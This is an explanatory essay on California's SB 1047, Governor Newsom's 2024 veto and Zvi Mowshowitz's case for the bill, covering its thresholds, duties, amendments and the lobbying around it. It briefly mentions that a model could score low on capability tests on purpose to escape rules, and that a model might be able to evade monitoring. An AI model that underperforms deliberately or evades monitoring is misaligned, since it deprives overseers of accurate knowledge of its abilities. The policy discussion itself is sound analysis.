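# Zvi Mowshowitz on Governor Newsom's Veto of California's AI Safety Bill SB 1047

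## SB 1047, the veto and Mowshowitz's posts

SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a California bill on the safety of the largest AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. The bill would have required the developers of the most expensive models to write, publish and follow a plan to prevent a catastrophe. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced it in February 2024. Both houses of the legislature passed it in August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

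Zvi Mowshowitz writes *Don't Worry About the Vase*, a newsletter known for its very long weekly write-ups of AI news. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, said in Hyperdimensional's *A Rebuttal to Zvi Mowshowitz* that Mowshowitz writes well over 10,000 words a week, but still recommended subscribing. Mowshowitz usually reads a bill in full before judging it. He read all of SB 1047 in February, May and August, and ended up a firm supporter.

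### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to the governor, applied only to "covered models", which were those trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a computing cost of more than $100 million based on average cloud prices. A model trained with 2×10^26 operations for $80 million would have exceeded the first threshold but not the second, so its developer would have had none of the bill's safety duties. At the same price per operation, a model would have been covered only if its training used more than 2.5×10^26 operations.

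From 2027 a state agency could change the threshold for operations, but changing the dollar threshold would take a new law, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation. *Guide to SB 1047* predicted that computing would be so cheap by then that the dollar threshold would determine whether nearly any model was covered. In that case, the agency could shrink the set of covered models but hardly enlarge it.

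Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on additional data, which adjusts its internal parameters. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model and took on the duties for it. For smaller jobs, on Mowshowitz's reading, responsibility stayed with the original developer. (The final wording is clumsier than that. Read literally, the clause on fine-tuned copies reaches only those that cost more than $10 million, which can hardly have been the intention.)

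The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did what would be a serious crime if a person did it. The definition included other harms of comparable gravity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

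Before training started, SB 1047 required a developer to secure the model against theft and misuse and to write a safety and security protocol (SSP). The SSP had to set out the precautions against critical harm, the tests for unreasonable risk, the conditions for a shutdown and the procedure for changing the SSP itself, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The developer then had to publish the SSP, with redactions only to protect public safety, trade secrets and confidential information, and show the Attorney General the full version on request.

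Before releasing a model, the developer had to assess it and record the tests so that others could repeat them. If the model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, the developer could not release it. Every year the developer had to review the SSP, provide a statement of compliance signed by a senior officer and, from 2026, have an independent firm carry out an audit. The developer had 72 hours to tell the Attorney General about a safety incident, such as the theft of a model in circumstances that raised the risk of critical harm. Employees could take their concerns to the Attorney General or the Labor Commissioner, and the company could not stop or punish them for doing so. Operators of very large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model.

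The developer also had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the training run and every copy of the model under its control. The limit to copies under its control mattered most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, the developer publishes so that anyone can run or alter them on their own machines. Because nobody can recall those copies, some opponents concluded that open-weight developers could never comply and that the bill amounted to a ban. Mowshowitz replied that they had it backwards, since the developer did not have to shut down copies it could not reach. He did not think this limit made the world safer. In his first post on the bill, *On the Proposed California SB 1047*, he had already complained that the definition would fail in exactly the emergency where a full shutdown was needed.

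Most of the duties were qualified by "reasonable care", the ordinary standard of negligence law, which requires the caution a sensible person would use in the circumstances, weighing costs against benefits. In the *Guide*, Mowshowitz borrowed a legal publisher's example of a driver who speeds at night with her headlights off and runs a stop sign. If she crashes, she has failed the standard and will probably have to pay for the damage. The standard does not require proof that a product is safe. Under SB 1047, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's SSP, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with similar developers' plans, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. One weakness of comparing developers, which Mowshowitz listed among the objections, is that a careless developer can seem reasonable if the whole industry is careless.

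The Attorney General would have enforced the bill. The large fines applied only where a violation had caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. They could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used in training for a first violation and 30% for any later one. If a company spent $200 million on computing to train a covered model, released it negligently, and the model caused a critical harm, the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $20 million, or up to $60 million if the company had violated the law before. Damages would be added to the fine and would be much larger, since the bill's monetary threshold for critical harm started at $500 million.

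Mowshowitz pointed out that such a company would probably lose in court under existing law too, so he saw SB 1047 mainly as a transparency law. The public would know who was training the biggest models and what precautions they had promised. After a disaster, a plaintiff could cite the SSP and ask whether the developer had followed it.

### How the text changed

*On the Proposed California SB 1047* appeared on the forum LessWrong on 14 February 2024, a week after Wiener introduced the bill. The text was quite different then, covering any model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024 and any model likely to match such a model's performance, whatever it cost. Mowshowitz counted at most three existing models that might qualify, none of them open-weight, and called the bill a good beginning. He worried mostly about loopholes. A developer could escape the main duties by showing in advance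 that a model would be safe, for instance because it would score below an existing one on standard tests. He listed ways to cheat at this, including a model that scores low on purpose.

The bill drew little attention until a wave of objections in the spring. Mowshowitz answered them in *Q&A on Proposed SB 1047* on 2 May and in a magazine article, *Why Is Everyone Suddenly Furious About AI Regulation?*, which noted that most companies building the models the bill covered have their headquarters in California. The blogger Scott Alexander, who was sceptical at first, relied on these pieces when he concluded in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that SB 1047 was "actually a pretty good bill".

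The *Q and A* also proposed fixes to the bill. Under the draft at the time, anyone could train an open-weight model much further and leave the original developer legally responsible for it. Mowshowitz suggested transferring responsibility once the extra training exceeded 25% of the original computation or 10^26 operations, whichever was lower. He also wanted the $500 million figure indexed to inflation. The June amendments included a 25% threshold and the indexing, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, which quoted Mowshowitz to explain the new rule.

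Mowshowitz disliked another of the June changes, which he called "The Big Flip" in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, posted on 6 June. The definition of a covered model no longer included cheaper models that performed as well as the expensive ones. He blamed industry lobbyists and false claims about the bill. By August he had accepted the $100 million floor, which at least made it easy for small companies to tell whether the law applied to them.

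The Assembly Appropriations Committee made the last big round of changes on 15 August, many of them following suggestions from the AI company Anthropic. It replaced the "reasonable assurance" standard with the less strict "reasonable care". It dropped the Frontier Model Division, a planned state office to oversee the law, and sent most of that office's reports to the Attorney General instead. It kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models to approve audit rules, computation thresholds and non-binding guidance. The committee also removed the penalty of perjury for false statements, set the $10 million floor for fine-tuning, and limited the large fines to cases of actual harm or imminent risk.

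This upset some supporters. In *Why California's AI safety bill should (still) be signed into law*, Marcus wrote that the day had broken his heart. He also shared a summary by the ethicist Carissa Véliz, according to which the Attorney General could no longer sue over negligent practices before a catastrophe. That overstates the loss, because under the final text the Attorney General could still seek an injunction before any harm occurred, and fines over an imminent threat. But Mowshowitz thought an early injunction would be hard to win, and found it "rather scary" to hold back serious fines until after large harms.

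### The best light-touch bill

*Guide to SB 1047* appeared on LessWrong on 20 August, five days after the committee vote. It called the weakened text "by far the best light-touch bill we are ever going to get".

Part of the argument was that the law would affect few people. Academics and nearly all start-ups could ignore it, and the few companies it covered would choose their own precautions, with no official checklist to follow. Mowshowitz expected the yearly audit to be the main new expense and guessed that it would be less than 1% of the cost of training. He cited a prediction market, which he said was very lightly traded, that gave an 81% chance of an audit costing under $500,000.

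In return, the public and the government would see what the developers were doing, which Mowshowitz thought was what they most lacked. He also expected that if a catastrophe came first, lawmakers would rush to write a harsher and worse law.

Mowshowitz said he would have preferred a stronger bill. He also named three groups with good reason to oppose this one: people who see no catastrophic risk in AI, people who reject regulation on principle, and people who think AI companies should be free to deploy even when they are negligent about catastrophe.

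Ball never accepted the label. The day after the veto, in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047*, he called the bill sweeping and said it covered liability, customer checks at data centres, a new auditing industry with a regulator over it, whistleblower rules and a plan for a state-owned computing cluster. The bill did cover many subjects. But he had conceded, in Hyperdimensional's *SB 1047 is Amended*, that if the feared dangers were real, a law like this would be among the lightest ways of dealing with them. He didn't believe they were real, or that lawmakers should act on guesses about an uncertain technology. He and Mowshowitz therefore disagreed much less about the bill's text than about the risk it was meant to address.

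### The votes and the veto

Published vote counts for SB 1047 conflict. Those below follow the official history, as copied in BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 1047*.

| Date in 2024 | Step | Ayes–noes |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Wiener introduces the bill | |
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 |
| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 |
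| 21 May | Full Senate | 32–1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48–16 |
| 29 August | Senate agrees to the Assembly's changes | 30–9 |
| 9 September | Legislature presents the bill to the governor | |
| 29 September | Newsom vetoes the bill | |

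Senate votes against the bill rose from one in May to nine in August, although amendments in between had mostly narrowed its text.

Mowshowitz's last long post before the floor votes, *SB 1047 Final Takes and Also AB 3211*, collected the final positions of companies, newspapers and public figures. In it, he stood by the *Guide*. In *AI #78*, a weekly issue from August, he wrote that the bill would almost certainly become law if Newsom wanted it to, and that California's legislators "never override a veto". They did not override this one. The last entry in the bill's official history, from the day of the veto, lists consideration of the veto as pending.

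Newsom's message objected that the bill singled out the largest models and ignored how people use them. Mowshowitz (2024) answered the message passage by passage in "Newsom Vetoes SB 1047", published on 1 October. The next weekly issue, *AI #84*, has no entry for the veto in its table of contents. Two weeks later, in *AI #86*, he was still using the bill's vocabulary, describing Anthropic's safety policy as what SB 1047 had called an SSP. His opinion of the bill had not changed since August. In the veto post, he called it probably the "most well-written, most well-considered and most light touch bill" that anyone was going to get, and warned those celebrating its defeat that they would regret it.

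## Newsom's stated reasons and Mowshowitz's case against them

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) mainly objected that SB 1047 singled out AI models by the money and computation used to train them, rather than by the risks they pose, whatever their size.

### The veto message

Newsom argued that a model's size is a poor guide to its danger. He said a small, specialized model could be as dangerous as the largest general ones, or more so, but the bill would not have covered it. Californians might then feel safer than they were.

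He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a system works in a high-risk setting, makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. Instead, he said, it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions", so long as a large system performed them. The bill would have covered a very large model answering questions about lost parcels, but not a small one helping to run an electrical grid.

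Newsom also wanted rules to be based on evidence of what AI systems can do and how fast they are improving, and to keep pace with those systems. He pointed to the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body then writing guidance on national-security risks, and to his own agencies' studies of how AI might threaten the state's critical infrastructure. He said work of this kind had led to more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks, which he had signed in the previous 30 days.

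Newsom still supported regulating the industry. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", wanted severe consequences for bad actors, and accepted that California might have to act alone if Congress did nothing. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) observed that Newsom did not deny in his veto message that SB 1047 was a serious attempt to govern the most powerful systems.

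Other opponents explained their reasoning more fully. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng, in *A victory for innovation and open source*, said the bill's basic mistake was to regulate a technology rather than its applications. Rohit Krishnan, who writes the newsletter Strange Loop Canon, expanded on the point about evidence. He argued that lawmakers should regulate in advance only if they know roughly what will happen as models grow, with something like the rigour of climate science, or have grounds to think that developers are hiding dangers, and he saw neither. He wanted the law to target malicious users and thought Newsom had done so, though the bills he cited dealt mostly with things like deepfakes, watermarks and misinformation.

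The best evidence that a model's size is a misleading guide to its capability was OpenAI's o1 models, released in mid-September, about two weeks before the veto. On a podcast with the law professors Rozenshtein, Frazier and colleagues (2024), *Gavin Newsom Vetos a Controversial AI Safety Bill*, Dean Ball described o1 as a version of GPT-4 that had learned to work through a problem, sometimes for minutes, before answering. Much of the improvement came from computation done while answering, which a training threshold does not count. The o1 models led the benchmarks, yet Ball did not think SB 1047 would have covered them, and he suspected that the smallest was far below the threshold.

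### Why Mowshowitz wanted rules for developers

Mowshowitz agreed with Newsom that the key question was whether to regulate AI models or their uses, but he gave the opposite answer. Newsom was leaning towards use-based regulation, which places duties on particular applications and the people who deploy them. Mowshowitz defended model-based regulation, which places duties on whoever develops a powerful model.

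Mowshowitz replied that Newsom's complaint about basic functions had the bill backwards, because SB 1047 restricted no functions. The developer had to judge whether the model was safe to release, and once it was released "you're in the clear". He argued that rules organised by function would be the ones to burden basic functions. He went slightly too far, because the developer still had duties after release. *California's AI Act Vetoed* divides the duties into those before training, those before release and those during use. But a shop that used the finished model to answer its customers would have had no duties under the bill.

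Mowshowitz's main argument was that rules about uses cannot prevent a catastrophe. People can quickly turn a capable general model to any purpose. A company that offers one to the public has little control over what customers do with it, and a company that publishes the weights has none. Terrorists and hostile governments would ignore a ban on certain uses. A ban also wouldn't restrain a model that was smarter than people and acted on its own, which Mowshowitz expected to see eventually. Nobody can take the model back after the harm is done. He concluded that only the developer can act in time, unless the state is prepared to intrude into everything people do with computers.

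Newsom's criteria of high-risk settings, critical decisions and sensitive data suggest hospitals, banks and power companies, which are easy to find and have a lot to lose by breaking the law. Somebody who asks a general chatbot for help making a pathogen is in none of these settings. The chatbot is answering a question, which is its most basic function, so a law that sorted systems by setting would probably put it in the lowest risk class.

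The argument is much weaker for ordinary harms. If an employer's software rejects applicants because of their race, the harm happens when the employer uses it, and the developer of the underlying model may have had no way to foresee it. Mowshowitz didn't deny that use-based rules could help here, but he thought society could deal with such harms as they came up and shouldn't build the whole policy around them.

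On evidence, Mowshowitz asked how Newsom could want to restrict uses without wanting to find out what the models could do. The tests in SB 1047 would have helped to show that. Krishnan answered that even a light law needs a clear benefit before anyone passes it. Ball, who was closer to Mowshowitz on this, told Rozenshtein and colleagues that the companies know far more than the public about where AI is heading, that transparency should come before other regulation, and that publishing safety plans was one of the bill's good ideas.

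### What use-based rules would cost

Second, Mowshowitz claimed that the alternative would be more expensive as well as less effective. He expected a growing list of rules about what deployers must ensure an AI does or never does, many of them vague and aimed at minor harms, and cited the EU's AI Act as the likely model. SB 1047 mostly required reasonable care, and it addressed harm beyond what people could have done without the model. He thought lawmakers who started from the idea that small models are also dangerous would drop both limits and simply order people to prevent the harm.

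The burden would then fall on those SB 1047 did not cover, such as start-ups and university laboratories, which would never have spent $100 million on training but might well deploy a model. Mowshowitz saw an early sign of this in AB 2013, which Newsom had already signed. It regulates disclosure rather than uses, but it has no size threshold. From 2026, anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, or substantially modifies one, has to post a summary of the training data covering twelve items. The law has exceptions for security, aviation and defence, but none for open-weight models.

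Mowshowitz took his best example from Ball, who dreaded use-based rules even more. Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional that one of Newsom's executive orders already required firms seeking state contracts to document all their uses of generative AI. He asked readers to imagine filing paperwork whenever they did something new with a computer. He thought limiting such rules to "high stakes" uses would not help much, because officials stretch these terms. American policy, for example, already counts casinos and ballparks as "critical infrastructure."

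When Ball described the same order to Rozenshtein and colleagues, he made it sound narrower, saying the form covered uses relevant to the project a firm was bidding on. He still thought some firms would find it easier to do the work on paper. The order is a fair example of how paperwork can discourage useful technology, but it applied only to firms that wanted to sell to the state. A legislature could also exempt small firms from use-based rules, but Mowshowitz was predicting what California's lawmakers would write, based on what they and the EU had written before.

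Rozenshtein challenged Ball, arguing that regulation by use was the only possible future. He gave the example of his own profession, in which lawyers who draft briefs with AI must make sure that the cases they cite exist. He expected other professions to need their own versions of that rule. Ball replied with a distinction that he admitted nobody else had adopted. He opposed writing new AI rules for every industry on the assumption that each one needs them, but favoured "conduct-based" regulation, which starts from existing law and adds to it only where experience has exposed a gap. He thought malicious deepfakes had exposed one in some states.

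Mowshowitz had written that he could see only two alternatives to model-level rules, an EU-style regime or doing essentially nothing. Ball's proposal is a reasonable third option for everyday harms, but it doesn't address the risk of a first catastrophe because it waits for harm to reveal the gap.

Ball, who opposed SB 1047, complained to Rozenshtein and colleagues that nobody knew what reasonable care would mean for a technology changing this fast, or when a model has "materially enabled" a harm. He could not see how anyone would publish the weights of much stronger models under such a law. He also objected that the bill would have reached practically every AI company in the world, making it effectively a federal law. These objections had little to do with a preference for use-based rules. After the veto, he suggested splitting the bill up and trying audits, whistleblower protection and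 transparency separately.

### Whether safety is a property of a model

The journalist Timothy Lee made the most careful case for looking beyond the model, in Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024). He imagined a legislator in 1984 who foresaw remote-controlled bombs, hidden cameras and spam, and made chip companies certify that no new chip posed an unreasonable risk of such things. Lee argued that the law would have failed because safety isn't a property of chips, since the same image sensor can go into a phone or a spy camera.

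Lee thought AI models were similar. Companies build a model into a product, such as a chatbot, a diagnostic tool or a car, before selling it to consumers. To judge the danger, a regulator has to know whether the system can act in the physical world, who will use it and whether a person checks its decisions. The developer of a general model can't foresee all of that. Lee treated how strict the law should be as a separate question. He agreed that SB 1047 was light in some ways, and that rules for systems could easily turn out heavier.

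Mowshowitz called this a relatively smart version of the argument but rejected it, because he thinks the ability to cause a catastrophe is very much a property of the model. He was harsher about Lee's treatment of open-weight models. Lee thought Wiener might have succeeded with a bill limited to proprietary models, since users can strip the safeguards from published weights and a strict rule would leave no room for large open-weight models. Mowshowitz objected that such a bill would demand safety from companies that restrict access to their models while excusing those that let anyone do anything with theirs.

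The chip comparison gets weaker the more a model contributes to the harm. A chip contributes very little to a bomb because the bomb-maker has to supply the knowledge, whereas a model that could guide an amateur through making a pathogen would supply the knowledge itself. A commenter on Understanding AI similarly argued that regulating systems is enough if AI will only ever be as dangerous as chips, but that fissile material is the better comparison if AI might be as dangerous as nuclear weapons. Publishing a model's weights also comes close to shipping a bare model, which may leave regulators no finished product to examine.

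### The threshold, two years later

Mowshowitz quoted a reaction to the veto from the machine-learning researcher Ashwinee Panda, who called Newsom's remark about small models remarkably prescient. Panda argued that dangerous abilities would start to appear in small models as more people copied distillation from the leading laboratories. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one.

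Panda was right about the direction. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the frontier. But distillation needs a strong model to copy. A law on the strongest models would at least cover the models in which a dangerous ability first appears, and might leave about a year to prepare before that ability reaches home computers. After that, nobody can police its uses, as Mowshowitz said.

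The 2026 figures count more heavily against the bill because they concern frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), discussed how AI companies might agree to limit the pace of development. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) highlighted Kaplan's disclosure that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Under its initial threshold, SB 1047 would have imposed no safety duties for any of those models.

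"Most" leaves room for exceptions. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, saw the disclosure as really bad news for plans that rely on monitoring computation. Vladimir Nesov replied there that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more. He put Fable 5.0 at perhaps 3×10^26 operations. If so, SB 1047 could have covered it but missed the models just behind it. He also guessed that newer methods get about three times as much out of each operation. If both guesses are right, a developer could now match Fable 5.0 with 10^26 operations, the bill's threshold.

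The state could have lowered that number without a new law, but not the $100 million threshold, so the agency could not have extended the bill to cheaper models. The clause on equally capable models, which the June amendments removed, would have worked better. The record-setting Claude models of 2026 would almost certainly have been covered by it.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimated that the cost of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. Scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025 and 0.04 cents less than 18 months later. SB 1047's dollar threshold concerned the cost of training a model, so these figures don't show how soon the threshold would have stopped working. They do suggest that a state which regulates uses of AI will have far more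 users to watch.

Newsom was right that a fixed number of operations is a poor measure of danger and that the rules would need updating. This does little to support use-based rules. The models that would have fallen below the threshold in 2026 were general models from one of the best-known AI companies, not the small, specialised ones he warned about. The bill would have missed them only because it used the wrong test.

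The obvious replacement is a test of what a model can do. The figures that Radar Digital took from Kaplan's article show why a single number from training is not enough. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet were almost equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Anthropic attributes the differences to later reinforcement learning. Kaplan proposed considering the finished model's abilities together with whether it can evade monitoring and how much of the work of building new systems AI is doing. Outside evaluators would have access to the companies' internal processes. These proposals all concern models and their developers, so they belong on Mowshowitz's side of the argument.

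The drafters counted operations rather than testing capabilities because SB 1047's duties started before training, when a developer can estimate the computation but has no model to test. Developers can also game capability tests, as Mowshowitz had warned when he read the first draft.

Lawmakers could also lower the threshold. In October 2026 a federal draft with a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs was circulating in Congress, and David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. He later said the cutoff was about 100 times below the leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), but the gap was less than tenfold for most of that year's Claude models.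 Still, his worry about start-ups is a legitimate one for anyone who liked SB 1047 because it spared them.

Sacks allowed that some of the draft's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies. A law whose coverage depended on the company would include Anthropic no matter how little it spent training its next model, and would exempt start-ups. It would also miss a small firm that trained a dangerous model on a small budget, the case Newsom raised in 2024.

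## Whether the stated reasons were the real ones, and what lobbying did

Mowshowitz did not believe that Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it covered too few models. Most of his evidence was a remark Newsom made in public twelve days before the veto.

### The remark of 17 September

On 17 September, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, interviewed Newsom on stage at Dreamforce, the company's conference. Newsom said that California wanted regulation that "supports risk-taking, but not recklessness". He said SB 1047 made that difficult because of its outsized impact and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community" (Fortune, 2024). According to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024), he was also weighing which risks of AI were demonstrable and which were hypothetical, and he called some of the other AI bills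 on his desk "more surgical".

Mowshowitz thought the veto message contradicted Newsom's earlier worry that the bill would deter small developers, because Newsom now objected that it didn't cover them. He thought Newsom would obviously have been even more likely to veto a broader bill with a lower size threshold. In his view, powerful people who act for reasons that would sound bad if stated tend to give a new reason afterwards, often by reversing an earlier complaint.

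Mowshowitz listed three explanations he thought more likely, without choosing between them. Newsom may have worried about the effect on industry and innovation, the industry may have lobbied him successfully, or he may have done what he thought would help him become president. All three could easily have influenced him.

The argument works well against the complaint about small models. Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, put the number of people who opposed it for that reason at zero. The argument works less well against the rest of the message, in which Newsom also said that the bill might curtail innovation and wasn't based on evidence. Those points match what he had told Benioff. CalMatters (2024) reported that he had publicly said much the same in May, when he warned an AI symposium that over-regulating could put California in "a perilous position".

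"The little guy" was also Mowshowitz's gloss. Newsom had mentioned open source, and opponents argued that SB 1047 could hurt small firms despite exempting them. Many start-ups build on models that larger companies publish for free, and they would lose out if the bill made those companies afraid to publish.

Dean Ball believed the part of the veto message in which Newsom said he wanted to regulate AI more in future, and Mowshowitz agreed on that point. On the day of the veto, according to the California Governor's Office (2024), Newsom also signed a bill expanding the state's study of AI threats to infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties.

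Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, welcomed the news that Newsom shared the company's view that AI needs the right rules. Mowshowitz saw this as diplomacy, and as the right move for someone in Clark's position. Clark's statement is weak evidence that Newsom was sincere, because Anthropic had good reason to be polite to him before the next bill.

### Who lobbied, and what they argued

Newsom himself suggested that lobbying mattered. Days before the veto, he called SB 1047 a rare bill where the decision "depends on who the last person on the call was", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024).

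The loudest opponent was Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, a venture capital firm with holdings in nearly 100 AI companies. In a letter to Wiener on 2 August, Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued that the $100 million threshold would not protect start-ups, because several of its own companies had raised more than that to pay for training. But raising $100 million is not the same as spending it on computing for a single model. The firm also objected that developers would have to describe uncertain risks under penalty of perjury, and that a business could suddenly lose a model it relied on if the Attorney General had it shut down. It argued too that the law would burden interstate commerce unconstitutionally, and that making weapons of mass destruction was already a crime. The August amendments addressed some of these complaints, including the one about perjury.

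Meta, which had published the weights of its Llama models, had the most to lose from rules on open-weight releases. Its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, complained of "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment".

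OpenAI objected that this kind of regulation should be left to the federal government. In its letter of 21 August, OpenAI (2024) supported the bill's focus on safety but argued that biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security, which federal agencies understand better. Mowshowitz complained that the letter took four pages to make one point and never named a provision that would be harmful in a federal law. He also noted that OpenAI was backing AB 3211, a California bill on labelling AI-generated content, which would have had effects far beyond the state. These positions were not quite inconsistent, since OpenAI's letter left deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states.

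Several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill, which was unusual for state legislation. In a letter released by House Science Committee Democrats (2024), Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, told Wiener that she rarely gave the state legislature her views. A later letter to the Speaker of the California Assembly, also from House Science Committee Democrats, made a more substantial argument, calling AI safety "fundamentally an unsolved technical challenge" and saying that the tests and standards a developer would need were still badly underdeveloped. Nancy Pelosi, the former House Speaker, called the bill ill-informed.

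Pelosi cited Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had written in Fortune that the bill's "kill switch" would devastate open source. The article did not mention that Li had recently founded an AI company, World Labs, with money from a16z. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he named her among the experts who would help design its replacement. Li replied to the bill's supporters that if start-up founders had a conflict of interest, so did the big technology companies, which had always had the most influence. That is a fair reply about who should advise the governor, but it doesn't excuse leaving the investor out of the article.

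Trade groups also wrote to Newsom. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024) objected to "unrealistic guarantees" and to the customer checks at data centres. A joint letter published by NetChoice (2024), a technology trade association, said the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse", which is very close to what Newsom wrote in September.

On the other side, Anthropic told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it wasn't certain of this. It liked the published safety plans but still had doubts about the customer checks and about enforcement before any harm had occurred. Even this qualified support led Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, to warn publicly that Anthropic's customers would notice how "decelerationist" the company was, which Mowshowitz took as a threat. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would probably have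 had to comply, said it was a tough call but that California should probably pass the bill.

The bill's three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. Many members of the Hollywood actors' union SAG-AFTRA, including its president, signed a letter asking Newsom to sign the bill.

### The charge of disinformation

Mowshowitz accused a16z and others of a "systematic well-funded disinformation campaign". *Lies and deception*, co-written by the journalist Garrison Lovely, makes the most detailed case for this by comparing a16z's claims with the bill's text. The firm had falsely claimed that developers would have to prove that their models "can't possibly be used" for anything hazardous. The bill at the time required "reasonable assurance", and stated that this "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty".

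Critics also claimed that the shutdown rule would kill open-source AI. In a letter to both firms on 1 July, Wiener (2024) said the rule had never been meant to cover copies outside the developer's control, and that a recent amendment had made this "crystal clear". If the earlier text needed clarifying, critics had some excuse for misreading it. Those who repeated the claim in August, as Li did, had less excuse because the amendment had already been made.

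Y Combinator had said that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener also called this "categorically false", because perjury requires a deliberate lie. Andreessen Horowitz replied that an officer would have to swear to guesses about the size of future harms, and that the fear of guessing wrong would be enough to deter developers. This is a better argument than Y Combinator's, but it doesn't show that developers could be jailed for an honest mistake.

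Wiener also overstated his case when he wrote that the Attorney General could sue only if a catastrophe had occurred. Even the narrower final text allowed suits without one.

Mowshowitz's favourite example of the confusion was the "limited duty exemption", which in early drafts exempted models shown in advance to be safe. He said this clause only narrowed the bill, and that opponents had it removed without understanding it. If so, they made the bill slightly stricter for every model it still covered. He admitted that he was only presuming they had misunderstood. Some may have objected to the legal risk of claiming the exemption wrongly, or thought that no developer could ever qualify.

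The false claims also spread to people with more authority. Pelosi cited Li's article and the congressional letter to Newsom, and OpenAI then cited Pelosi. According to Sunny Gandhi of Encode Justice, the letter also wrongly stated that firms would have to follow federal guidance that did not yet exist, when some guidance did exist and the bill didn't require anyone to follow it.

But the opposition also included people who neither belonged to a16z nor had been misled by it. *Lies and deception* itself names Ball and Timothy Lee as critics in good faith. Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on open-source software or models, supported the bill's goals but wrote that it had "significant room to be improved". After the veto, Martin Casado, the a16z partner who had campaigned hardest, told Fortune (2024) that he was tired of venture capitalists leading the debate, since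 "clearly I've got a bias".

### Which lobbying might have mattered

Mowshowitz thought a16z had swayed Newsom. His evidence was that Newsom had chosen Li as an adviser and wanted to regulate uses of AI, as a16z did. But Scott Alexander, who relied on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, thought a16z had attracted most of the attention on social media but might not have had the most political influence.

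Alexander put Ron Conway, a San Francisco investor, at the top of the list of people Newsom probably owed favours. Newsom faced a recall election in 2021, partly because he had attended a dinner in breach of his own pandemic advice. Conway helped organise technology executives against the recall and, according to Alexander, gave $200,000 himself. The Los Angeles Times also lists him among donors of more than $100,000. Alexander said Conway had apparently lobbied against SB 1047, but admitted he didn't fully understand why. He guessed something similar was true of Tan and Reid Hoffman, another investor and a large Democratic donor.

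Jason Kinney, a lobbyist and long-time adviser to Newsom, figures in both accounts. According to Transformer's opinion piece *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a16z hired him to work on the bill. The dinner that helped start the recall was Kinney's birthday party. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom's friendship with lobbyist who threw French Laundry party brings questions* (2020) described concern about his double role nearly four years before the veto.

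All of this shows that opponents had access to Newsom, but not what they told him in private or whether it changed his mind. Spending figures don't settle it either, because the nearly $800,000 that Meta and Google together spent on lobbying the state in the first half of 2024 covered dozens of other policies as well as SB 1047. Conway, Hoffman and Tan all praised the veto, but people praise decisions they wanted whether or not they influenced them.

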